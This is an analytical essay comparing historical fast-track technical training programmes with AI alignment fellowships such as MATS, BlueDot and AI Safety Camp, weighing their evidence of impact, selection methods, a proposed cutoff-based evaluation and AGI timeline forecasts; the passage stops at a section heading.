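After the Second World War, the US Navy wanted a nuclear-powered submarine, but few engineers understood reactors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology* describes how Hyman Rickover, the officer behind the submarine, and Alvin Weinberg, the laboratory's research director, founded the Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology in 1950 to train engineers. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, sponsored the school.

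Students needed a bachelor's degree. The subjects the school accepted ranged from chemistry and mathematics to civil and aeronautical engineering, according to Physics Today's *Reactor Technology* (1964). The course lasted twelve months and by 1964 covered how to supervise a reactor and assess its hazards. Over fifteen years the school taught roughly 1,000 people, or fewer than 70 a year.

The school prepared students for jobs with the Commission or its contractors, according to Physics Today's *New Courses* (1951). Many already worked for one or the other. *The Atomic Energy Commission and Nuclear Education* (Poor, 1963) describes a long history of training Commission and contractor staff. Naval officers also attended, and ORNL credits Rickover with personally tailoring their syllabus. For students who already had jobs, the course was conversion training that they could use as soon as they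 returned to work.

The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, less than five years after the school was founded. The school's contribution is unclear because the laboratory had trained some of the Navy's people before the school opened. No one appears to have tracked how many of the school's graduates stayed in the field or did research.

The school supplied engineers while universities built up their own programmes, and the Commission closed it in 1965. *Reactor school closes* (Physics Today, 1965) cites as one reason that universities had become better able to offer master's degrees and doctorates in nuclear engineering. Two years earlier, Poor, who directed the Commission's education programmes, had said that the Commission kept reviewing its courses to make sure universities did not already offer them.

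### Radiation safety in twelve months

Radiation safety became a specialism during the Second World War. After the first nuclear chain reaction, in December 1942, physicists at the University of Chicago began working out how to protect people from far more radioactive material than anyone had handled before. They became known as health physicists. By 1944 Oak Ridge was training others to protect workers at the new plutonium reactors in Washington state.

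The Atomic Energy Commission began supporting these trainees with fellowships in 1948, and in 1950 it moved the teaching to Vanderbilt University and the University of Rochester. Each started with about 20 fellows. The fellows were graduates who spent an academic year studying physics, biology and radiation protection, then three months doing practical work at a national laboratory. Physics Today's *Radiological Physics* (1952) gives the basic stipend as $1,500 a year, rising to $2,500 for a fellow with a wife and two children.

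The organisation that ran the fellowships followed up its fellows several times. *ORAU*, its official history (Pollard, Andrews and colleagues, 1980), reports that 823 of 882 former fellows replied to the last survey, in 1971, and that 677 of those who replied (82 percent) were working or studying in health physics. Even if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the figure would be 77 percent of all 882.

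This is much better evidence of retention than there is for CyberCorps, since so few people failed to reply. But the survey included people who had only recently finished, and there was no comparison group. Nuclear power was also growing, so health physicists had little reason to leave.

The fellows did well in their profession's certification exams too. About 85 percent of those with a final result passed, compared with about 52 percent of other candidates who had spent at least a year in graduate school. The fellowships may have taught them more, or the Commission may have picked better students.

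Of the 661 fellows with jobs in 1971, 145 (22 percent) were teaching health physics at universities. By comparison, only 0.3 percent of CyberCorps scholars went straight into faculty jobs. Pollard and colleagues don't say how many fellows did research. But the Commission later let fellows continue for a second and third year towards a doctorate, and many of the academics probably did, so for them the first twelve months were the start of a doctorate.

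### The doctorate and the first grant

In the United States, people who earned a computer science doctorate in 2024 finished a median of 5.6 years after starting the doctoral programme, 7.0 years after first starting graduate school and 8.2 years after earning their bachelor's degree, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. In mathematics, the medians were 5.3, 6.1 and 7.0 years.

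A funder who pays for new doctoral places should use the shortest of these figures, because the others include time spent on earlier master's degrees, and the longest also includes years spent in jobs. Even the shortest is a little optimistic, since it excludes people who dropped out.

Becoming an independent researcher usually takes much longer. NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) reports that scientists win their first major grant at a median age of 42, or 41 for those with a PhD. New doctoral graduates in biology are typically about 30, assuming they earned their bachelor's degree at 22. That suggests a gap of roughly eleven years between the PhD and the first major grant, though the two figures describe different people.

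Many of these scientists were probably running a laboratory before they won the grant, so 41 overstates the age at which they became independent. In computer science, where companies employ many researchers, people can also lead projects without winning a comparable grant. The median age among early-stage investigators is 40 (NIH, 2026), but this group includes only scientists who finished training within about the past ten years, which lowers the median.

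Scientists can become independent sooner if a funder allows it. In 2025 NIH gave 12 people their first major award through a scheme for very junior scientists, and their median age was 34. This suggests that the age of 41 partly reflects how NIH distributes its money, but the 12 were an exceptional group, so it doesn't show that most scientists could lead a laboratory at 34.

The median age also leaves out anyone who never wins a grant. The number of scientists winning their first grant fell 30 percent, from 2,477 in 2021 to 1,735 in 2025, yet the median age hardly changed. NIH says the number fell partly because it had begun paying for more grants in full at the start.

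Doctoral students do research while they train, so the field gets some work from them before they graduate. More than half of the students in the IGERT evaluation had published a journal article in the previous two years. If a student spends two years mainly on courses and then works for 3.6 years at half the rate of a trained researcher, the field gets 1.8 years' worth of research before the student graduates. A weather cadet, by contrast, did no useful work for the Army during the course, which lasted only eight months.

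### The programmes compared

The times in this table run from a person's entry, except where it says otherwise.

| Programme | Length of training | First useful work | Independent research | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime weather course | 33 weeks to 9 months | Straight after the course | No figures | Official history, careers not followed |
| Oak Ridge reactor school | 12 months | Straight after the course | No figures | Little beyond the number of students |
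| Radiological physics fellowships | 12 months | Within about a year | No figures | Survey with 93% response, no comparison group |
| Epidemic Intelligence Service | 2 years | After a short course | No figures | Good records, no comparison group |
| NIH Associate Training Program | 2 to 3 years | During training | Not dated, but 69% took research jobs | Comparison group, whole careers |
| Sloan postdoctoral fellowships | 2 years | During training | No figures | No known evaluation |
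| Burroughs Wellcome programmes | Doctorate or postdoc | During training | Often over 4 years after the doctorate | CVs from about 60%, no comparison group |
| IGERT | 5.6 years | During training | No figures | Matched comparison group |
| CyberCorps | Up to 3 years | Usually within 6 months of graduating | Few became researchers | Placement records, no comparison group |
| Ordinary US doctorate in biology | 5.7 years | During training | About 11 years after the doctorate | National data, different people at each stage |

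The column for independent research is nearly empty because hardly anyone has measured how long people take to reach that stage. Only the NIH Associate Training Program combines fairly short training with good evidence that it produced researchers. Its trainees were already doctors, so the two years cover only the last stage of their training.

### Why the short courses were possible

All three short courses took people with adjacent training. A physics student who already knew calculus and thermodynamics could start studying the atmosphere immediately. When the Army recruited school leavers, it had to add a year of training. The bioinformatics conversion awards had the same appeal as the short courses because their fellows already had doctorates.

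The courses also had expert teachers from the start. As the weather course grew, the Army kept some of the best graduates of each class to teach the next, which can make a programme grow quickly. At New York University, the aim was one instructor for every 20 students. If a school with 10 instructors and 200 students keeps one in every 20 graduates as an instructor, it will have 20 instructors and can teach 400 students in the next class. After another 33 weeks, it will have 40 instructors and can teach 800.

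A programme can grow by keeping its graduates on as teachers only if they can help to teach the course as soon as they finish it. Research supervisors usually need years of experience, so a new area of research can't grow this way. The method also caused problems for the Army. Officers in the field complained that the universities were keeping the best graduates, and some lectures had more than 350 students.

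Another advantage was that the teachers largely agreed on what to teach. The weather course was adapted from one that MIT had developed over about 15 years. A field whose experts disagree about basic methods would have trouble writing such a syllabus. Meteorology was still a young science, though, and its gaps showed in the graduates' work. Early in 1943, the Army heard that few of its new officers could analyse the winds and other weather problems peculiar to the tropics, a subject that still needed research.

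Finally, graduates had jobs waiting, so they didn't spend months applying for posts. Many students at the reactor school already had employers, and weather cadets were under military orders. But an employer that guarantees jobs can change its mind, as the Army did in 1943 and the federal government did with CyberCorps in 2025.

### Researchers or skilled operators?

The weather course produced forecasters, as intended. In April 1943 Rossby complained that officers with at most eight months of training were setting the Army's weather policy. That much training, he wrote, "certainly is not sufficient to make a man a professional meteorologist". He wanted more influence for senior scientists like himself, but he had also helped design the course and knew what it left out.

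Later that year, Rossby offered to teach an advanced course to experienced forecasters. The Army's weather staff thought his plan excellent for second-year graduate students but too academic for wartime. Instead, they set up their own refresher course, which lasted nine weeks and later eleven. Some of the forecasters who took it complained that it was too elementary and covered too little about recent advances.

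The reactor school is harder to classify. In 1964 it taught people to supervise reactors and assess their hazards, which is skilled operation. But in 1950 nobody had yet built a submarine reactor, so some of its early students must have gone on to work on new designs. That work is closer to research, even if their employers had already chosen the problem.

Health physics has the best claim to have produced researchers, but the Commission's doctoral fellowships seem to have sent a larger share of people into universities. The Commission supported 552 doctoral students in the physical sciences between 1948 and 1952. Of the 387 known to have taken jobs when their fellowships ended, 177 (46 percent) went to universities or colleges. Only 25 percent of the health physics fellows with jobs in 1971 worked at one, including those who taught other subjects. The comparison is rough because one survey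 covered first jobs and the other current jobs, and because the health physics fellowships were partly meant to staff reactors and laboratories.

A short course can be enough when a field needs people to use existing methods, and it may lead some of them into research later. If the field needs people to invent new methods, the quickest source is probably researchers who have already learned to do that in another subject, like the mathematicians and physicists who moved into bioinformatics.

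## What is known about the programmes that train alignment researchers?

Weather cadets and radiation-safety fellows spent up to a year learning methods that already existed. Most programmes for alignment researchers are shorter, yet some expect participants to do original research. Many alumni stay in the field, and the most quoted figure is about 80 percent. But no programme appears to have published a comparison with similar applicants it rejected, so nobody knows how many of those alumni would be working in the field without the programme.

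### From one week to twelve

Introductory courses reach the most people. Students read about the alignment problem and discuss it in small groups, usually online and alongside a job or degree. BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit, runs one of the best-known courses. It has taught over 7,000 people since 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Training Programs*, a machine-compiled reference.

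Bootcamps are full-time and teach practical skills. ML4Good's bootcamps last about a week, and the technical ones combine coding with some AI policy. A project manager who attended its AI governance bootcamp in Lyon wrote in *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* that it provided working knowledge and useful contacts, but would probably be too broad for someone already set on alignment research. ARENA's bootcamp lasts five weeks and focuses on the machine-learning skills needed for alignment experiments.

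Mentored fellowships are research apprenticeships like NIH's Associate Training Program, but much shorter. The best documented is MATS, which has offices in Berkeley and London. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs a similar fellowship called Astra. The AI company Anthropic also runs one, which pays $2,100 a week. Longterm Wiki reports that Anthropic has hired over 40 percent of its fellows. Recruiting this way lets a company watch people work before hiring them, but it would presumably have filled most of those jobs anyway.

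SPAR and AI Safety Camp organise part-time research projects. AI Safety Camp began in 2018 and lets fairly inexperienced researchers lead projects, so it can run many more of them than a programme that relies on senior mentors.

| Programme | Length | Places | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 alignment course | Part-time | 342 offers | £440 per student |
| ML4Good bootcamps | About a week | About 20 each, 12 times a year | About €1,500 per participant |
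| ARENA bootcamp | 5 weeks | 33 in 2024 | No figure |
| MATS fellowship | 12 weeks, longer for some | About 120 per cohort | About $27,000 per fellow |
| AI Safety Camp | Part-time | No figure | $60,000 to $300,000 a year in total |

The cost of MATS comes from Longterm Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program* and may be out of date. ARENA's number comes from *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report*, in which Li, JamesH and Fox (2024) judged the bootcamp a success by four criteria: attracting strong participants, teaching them machine learning, introducing them to the AI safety community and speeding up their move into the field. Meeting the first criterion does not show that a programme taught its participants anything.

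Several programmes have become hard to get into. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and ML4Good gets 130 to 150 applications for each 20-person bootcamp. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete an AI safety research programme in 2026. If there are far fewer jobs than that, many of the graduates who find one will have taken a job that somebody else would have filled.

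Some newer programmes convert people well into another career. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a fellowship for senior security professionals and a residency of six weeks to six months at Anthropic for established technical leaders. These resemble the bioinformatics conversion awards more than the student fellowships do, but they are too new to have outcomes.

### Before and after a course

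BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* compares what the course's students were doing before and after it. The course received 450 applications in 2022 and offered places to 342 people. BlueDot judged from their application forms that 18 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it surveyed alumni and searched their LinkedIn profiles, websites and blogs, and counted 123 who were working on AI safety roughly full-time. That is 36 percent of the 342, although BlueDot gives 37 percent.

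The online search was a good idea because it can find people who ignore surveys. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the course from everything else that happened to its students over about two years, when ChatGPT came out and interest in AI safety grew rapidly. One of the people who had run the course acknowledged in 2024 that students take such courses because they are already interested, which makes it impossible to know which of their later steps were due to the course.

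The course spent about £1,400 for each person it brought into the field if all 105 additional people came because of it, or about £14,000 if nine in ten would have come anyway. BlueDot could narrow that range by checking what the 108 applicants who did not get an offer went on to do. They were presumably weaker candidates on average, but if a quarter of them were also working on AI safety by 2024, the course would look much less important than the before-and-after figures suggest.

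AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside assessment that tried to exclude people who would have joined the field anyway. Holton, of the research firm Arb, estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. That works out to roughly $1,200 to $1,500 per participant. For comparison, supporting one person to study AI safety for a year costs $53,000, according to the assessment.

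Holton's estimate is much lower than BlueDot's 31-point increase, and more believable, but it still depends on a judgement about what participants would have done without the camp. According to the assessment, people who became much more involved in the field after the camp may not have needed it, since it attracts people who are already interested. The published figures also don't allow for displacement.

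### What MATS alumni report

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46 percent) replied. Of these, 49 percent had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, where control means keeping AI systems safe even if they are not aligned. Another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. MATS and others have often quoted the combined figure of 78 percent.

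The response rate implies about 157 alumni. The true share still in the field could be anywhere from 36 percent, if everyone who didn't reply had left, to 90 percent, if they had all stayed. It is probably well inside those limits, but alumni who stayed in the field may have been more willing to reply.

"Independently" is also a loose category that would include both someone with a research grant and a long list of papers and someone between jobs. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found living on short grants too stressful. Counting only the 49 percent with jobs or internships would be too strict, since some independent researchers do excellent work, but it is closer to what most funders would mean by placement.

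MATS also asked what difference the programme had made. Seventy-eight percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Because the figure combines the two answers, we can't tell how many respondents chose the weaker "possibly". About a quarter said MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month, including 10 percent who said more than six months. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers publish and anyone can post.

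Thirty percent of respondents said they would have taken part in MATS without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. This is some evidence for the sceptics' view that MATS selects people who would have entered the field anyway. But people might also work unpaid for three months because they can't get the same mentorship elsewhere, so the answer is better evidence of how much they wanted to join MATS than of what they would have done if it had rejected them.

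One MATS alumnus, the founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wrote that the organisation would not exist without the programme. Founders may exaggerate, as Fauci may have done about NIH, but someone who met colleagues and funders through a programme has specific reasons to credit it. A new organisation can employ many researchers, so a few such cases could matter more than all the ordinary placements. They are also too rare to measure by comparing one group of a hundred people with another.

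MATS reported that 61 percent of the fellows who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024 were working full-time on AI safety about five months after the programme, and another 22 percent were doing some related work. The extension takes people who have already done well in the main programme, so their results are probably better than the average fellow's.

### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people answered. The results appear in *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?*, one part of *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses meant to help plan MATS's autumn 2026 intake. The set names no author or publisher, but whoever wrote it had access to MATS's internal records. It describes the survey as opt-in and skewed towards successful alumni, and recommends treating the results as an upper limit on what MATS achieves.

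Even as an upper limit, the employment figures are hard to use. In the text, the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations ranges from 50 to 80 percent or more, depending on the cohort, but the lowest figure in the table is 83 percent. Of the 106 people in the table, 95 percent appear to work for an AI safety organisation and 81 percent for a frontier lab (a company that develops the most advanced AI models), so at least three-quarters would have to work for both. Some respondents may have counted a company like Anthropic as both, but a coding mistake is also possible.

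Alumni also described in the survey how MATS had helped them. According to the survey's text, they mostly named connections and a stronger CV, and mentioned skills less often. But its table lists research or technical skill first, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. In the 2024 survey, 49 percent said MATS had improved their skills and 38 percent said it had given them credentials employers would recognise.

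The order matters because the two benefits affect the field differently. A fellow who becomes better at research can do work that would not otherwise have happened, while a better CV may only help a fellow displace someone equally good. Credentials still help employers find good candidates more easily, but a placement rate can't distinguish easier hiring from an increase in the number of researchers.

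The publication records are more reliable than either survey because they don't depend on alumni replying. *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracks papers by fellows from MATS's fifth to ninth cohorts. Of the 199 fellows it lists from the fifth to seventh cohorts, 73 percent had published at least once by May 2026. That included 84 percent of those who stayed for the extension and 62 percent of those who did not. As with the third year at NIH, the gap could be due as much to differences in who stayed as to the extra training.

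Among fellows in the eighth and ninth MATS cohorts, the publication record that reviewers saw in the application was one of the best predictors of publishing after the programme. An evaluator would therefore need to compare fellows with applicants who had published equally often before applying.

### One person, several programmes

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* collected 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. About 80 percent were still working in AI safety. Clay calls this figure rough because it came from a quick count that used AI tools and had no formal definition of AI safety work.

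The profiles came from LinkedIn, so the dataset includes only people who mention a fellowship there. Alumni who went back to ordinary software engineering have less reason to mention it, so the 80 percent figure is probably too high. Some people were also still on a fellowship when Clay counted them. About 30 of the 647, or 4.5 percent, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Whether they count as a success depends on one's view of those labs, and some people in the field would count them as a loss.

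The most useful finding may be how often people move between programmes. Of the alumni Clay studied, 12 percent had done another fellowship beforehand and 11 percent did another one afterwards. MATS tended to come after other fellowships, as 15 percent of its alumni had already done one and 7 percent went on to one. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, tended to come before them, as 10 percent of its alumni had already done another fellowship and 20 percent went on to one.

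Clay thought it inefficient that so many people needed a second fellowship. One reader replied that some people may need six months to change careers and others only three, which seems just as likely. Either way, funders can't count new researchers by adding up the programmes' placements. If someone goes from AI Safety Camp to MATS and then to a job, both programmes can report a placement, but the field has gained at most one researcher.

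Many people whom MATS turns down will join SPAR, ARENA or ERA instead, which complicates any comparison between MATS participants and rejected applicants. As in the NIH study, the comparison would measure what MATS adds to the training people can get elsewhere. A funder of MATS needs to know this, but the comparison would understate what the programmes achieve together.

### How MATS picks its fellows

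For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS received about 2,200 applications. A language model screened them and graded those that remained. For experimental research, the largest area, each applicant got a combined score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

About 600 people with the highest scores then applied to individual mentors, who ranked the candidates they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list.

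MATS adjusts the research-skills part of an applicant's score according to how close their experience is to the mentor's work. The score counts in full if the experience is close, at 85 percent if it is in a neighbouring area, and at 60 percent if it is more distant. A physicist who earned 8 out of 10 for research skills would therefore get 4.8, the same as someone with much weaker research skills who already worked on alignment. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation improved an applicant's chances more than any other kind of reference.

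Preferring people close to the field makes sense if MATS wants fellows who will be productive in twelve weeks. But these are also the people most likely to become alignment researchers without MATS. Training a physicist might add more to the field, even if the physicist finds the programme harder. Bioinformatics funders made the opposite choice when they reserved awards for people from outside biology.

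This selection does not predict very well how fellows will perform. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared the information in applications with mentors' later ratings of their fellows. The applications explained 8 percent of the variation in ratings in the seventh cohort, 34 percent in the eighth and 26 percent in the ninth. The text's summary, less than 25 percent in every cohort, is wrong for the eighth and ninth.

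The higher figures may still exaggerate how much an application reveals. Each is based on 55 to 67 fellows, and the later analyses used more measures than the first. Seven useless measures would appear to explain about 11 percent of the variation among 67 people by chance.

However, mentors rated only the people they had accepted. The application may be much better at separating promising applicants from hopeless ones than at ranking 60 people who all passed the same tests. Similarly, height is a weak predictor of who plays best in a professional basketball league, where nearly everyone is tall.

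This could also explain what *MATS fellow selection* calls the "CodeSignal paradox". In three cohorts, applicants who did well on CodeSignal, a coding test, were more likely to get into MATS, but once there, their mentors rated them no higher than other fellows. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight. But anyone who got in despite a poor score must have impressed a mentor in another way, so coding skill could matter a good deal among all applicants and still make no visible difference among fellows.

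The ratings are rather crude. Mentors scored fellows on subject knowledge, research, understanding of AI safety and commitment to its aims, but the four scores mostly rose and fell together, so they seem to reflect one general impression. The average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, which could mean that fellows' quality did not change, or that mentors rated each cohort against what they had come to expect.

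### The audit and its proposed study

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 talent programmes, including BlueDot, ARENA, MATS, SPAR, Astra, Anthropic Fellows and AI Safety Camp. She used AI to find what each had published about its results, then checked every figure against the original page. She estimated that funders had spent at least $70 million on such programmes.

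| What the programmes had published | Number out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate for the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside their main figure | 2 |

Some of the most impressive claims appeared in advertisements. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, told potential applicants that 90 percent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it had published no report supporting the figure. BlueDot, which had raised $35 million, said that a quarter of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but it did not define the term or give the number of graduates.

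The auditor noticed that the programmes with the most money tended to publish the least detail, and that AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. One of MATS's directors replied that AI Safety Camp had done so because its fundraising was going badly, and that programmes with secure funding had less reason to do the same. He added that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, had investigated MATS in detail several times. Coefficient Giving has not published those investigations, so nobody else can check whether they used a comparison group.

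The auditor proposed a regression discontinuity study. Nearly every programme scores its applicants and keeps the scores, so an evaluator could compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. The main outcome would be whether they were working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the admissions decision, and the secondary outcome would be publications. Both can largely be found on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the study would not need a survey.

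To guard against bias in the evaluation, readers of the audit suggested that programmes publish their definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the results, and that the person judging outcomes should not know who was admitted. Because applicants gave their details for an admissions decision, a programme would need either fresh consent or a documented legal case to use the data in research.

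Some evidence suggests that applicants just above and just below a cutoff are about equally promising. When a senior researcher revisited early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, the average had hardly changed, but individual ratings had typically moved by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. Of the two who did best, one had first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average.

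### Would it work at MATS?

A discontinuity study would be difficult at MATS, even though it has a numerical cutoff. Applicants who scored just high enough to reach the final 600 in 2026 still had almost no chance of an offer, because mentors hardly ever ranked people near the bottom of that group. Passing the cutoff therefore barely changed their chance of becoming a fellow, so comparing the outcomes of applicants just above and below it can't measure the fellowship's effect.

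The relevant cutoff is the point where each mentor stops making offers. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so most cutoffs separate one or two fellows from the next few people on a list. Simply comparing the fellows with the near misses on the waiting list would be more practical than analysing each mentor's cutoff.

Suppose that eighteen months later 80 percent of the 120 fellows and 65 percent of the 63 people on the waiting list are working in the field. That 15-point gap would equal the effect of NIH's programme on the people who attended it. The margin of error on the gap would be about 14 points either way, so the true figure could be close to zero or close to 30. Combining four cohorts of this size would reduce the margin to about 7 points. Most programmes are much smaller than MATS and would need to pool their data.

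MATS spends about $27,000 per fellow. If it raises a fellow's chance of becoming a researcher by 15 percentage points, it spends $180,000 for each researcher it adds, before allowing for displacement. If the effect is 5 points, the figure rises to $540,000. Funders currently can't tell which is closer to the truth.

Reapplications would complicate the study. According to *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26 percent of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before. Some people on the waiting list will get in later or take a place that a fellow has declined. As with the mentoring workshop for economists, the evaluator should keep everyone in their group from the first decision.

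Mentors may also judge an applicant's commitment from a conversation that leaves no record, as NIH's interviewers could.

### Speed, and the best fellows

MATS's director disputed the purpose of such a study. He wrote that MATS mainly aims to move talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, including people who might have got there eventually. It picks the strongest applicants it can and gives them a mentor, colleagues and computing power. He argued that if they had a better option, they would presumably take it.

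He objected more strongly to another reader's suggestion of a lottery. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and they would not accept people picked at random. He considers good mentors much scarcer than good fellows, so a slightly worse cohort could waste the time of people the field can't replace. The most important results take six to eighteen months to appear, and he expects AI to match people at most work within only a few years.

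The auditor replied that these are reasons to prefer her design, because a retrospective study would not require anyone to randomise applicants or any mentor to take a fellow they had not chosen. MATS already has application data from five cohorts going back to 2024, and the eighteen months have passed for the earliest of them.

Her reply seems right, and it answers most of the objections. The study would take some staff time, but the evaluator could search for several hundred people on public websites fairly quickly, especially with AI tools. The study could also test the argument about speed. If MATS makes careers start sooner, fellows should begin their first full-time job in the field earlier than people on the waiting list. The evaluator would have to record when each person started, because a single count at eighteen months would miss the benefit if those on the waiting list had caught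 up by then.

A harder problem is that most of a programme's impact may come from a few exceptional participants. Someone who helps select participants for ML4Good wrote that the best three in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Comparing people who were narrowly accepted with people who were narrowly rejected shows what a programme does for its 15th participant, but not for the best three, because nobody comparable to them gets rejected. In this person's experience, nobody the selectors rated near the bottom had turned out to be among the best.

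The auditor thinks the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to those near the cutoff. Neither of them has data on this. The ratings of the 60 junior researchers suggest that selectors often fail to recognise the best people in advance. If so, some future top researchers are near the cutoff, and a large enough comparison would include them.

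Even a good study of applicants would leave out the employers. The auditor suggested asking hiring managers who else had reached the final round, and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. Their answers would be opinions, but managers know who the other candidates were. If they usually had another candidate who was equally good, the programmes are mostly deciding who gets the jobs. The programmes may still save employers time and benefit mentors. MATS reports that, in a survey after its winter 2023–24 programme, the median mentor reported getting 10 percent more done because of the research managers MATS employs to support projects.

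The audit has already had some effect. ML4Good, which was not among the 17 programmes audited, responded by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used in a funding application. The assessment gives the survey response rate and the full cost of each outcome, and tries to estimate what happened to people who did not reply. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good plans to follow up applicants rejected from its next cohort. MATS said it was working on a new analysis of its impact. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have published a comparison.

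## Which programmes could pay off if only a few years remain?

If MATS's director is right that AI will match people at most work within a few years, a programme that takes six years to produce a researcher will finish too late. Retraining experienced engineers and scientists looks more promising, because the field already has more newcomers than its senior researchers can supervise. Doctoral funding is useful mainly if AI takes seven or more years to match people at most work, but even a small chance of that adds a lot to the funding's expected value.

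### How many years?

In 2026, informed people disagreed by decades about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

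The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed AI forecasts, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They assumed in both forecasts that nobody would deliberately slow development.

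The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot within a year. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a more cautious forecast published in August, Brendan Halstead gave that milestone a 60 percent chance by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035 (AI Futures Project, 2026). Three months later, both men thought AI would probably surpass human researchers in 2027.

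The experts' dates look too late. The same panel predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a person three to four hours. One model reached three hours and six minutes in May, before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

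But the November forecasts rely heavily on one new report, and much of its evidence is secret. The group has also changed its mind often and may do so again, so a funder can't rule out having either two years or twenty.

### The work that juniors used to do

The report that changed the forecasters' views came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining AI's effect on research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

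The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its staff had found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more individual researchers would have to get done to achieve a doubling. Better models come from both more computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to get four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises this to about ten times because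 the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps their work, and their answers vary with the question. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, according to Chen's article of the same title (2026).

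In the same month, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In a post, Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

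Mentors generally give new research fellows well-defined tasks that take a few days. Many people now finishing fellowships therefore compete with AI for the work they trained to do, though a fellow may also learn to decide which tasks are worth doing.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior posts had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August, its interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. People's attention had become the limit, because even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers increasingly wanted autonomy and judgement rather than expertise in a technical area.

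These figures cover the whole company, so they may not describe its alignment teams. The number of junior posts could also have risen even as their share fell, because the company may have been hiring more people overall.

### Too few people to supervise

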